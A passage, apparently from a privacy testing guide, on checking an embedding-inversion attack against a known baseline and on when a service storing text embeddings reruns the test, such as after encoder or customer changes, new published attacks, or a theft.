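To rule out the first problem, the testers can run their attack on GTR-base embeddings of 32-token Wikipedia passages. Two teams have recovered more than 90% of such passages exactly, so a much lower rate suggests that the attack is weak. A high rate shows that the basic program works, but it does not prove that the attack suits the service's own encoder and prompts.

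### When to repeat the test

The team should repeat the test before any change that affects what the records reveal or who can use them, such as a new encoder, shorter chunks, a different noise level, an extra metadata field, or a new partner or vendor. A change in customers can matter just as much. If a hospital starts using a service previously used by programmers, the stored records will come from prompts that mention more illnesses and names and differ in length.

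Attacks also improve while the monitor stays the same, as happened with Gaussian noise, so the service should rerun the test whenever researchers publish an attack that applies to its records, and at least once a year. After a theft, it should rerun the test with everything the thief may have taken, including the encoder and any text stored with the vectors, to find out which users it needs to warn.
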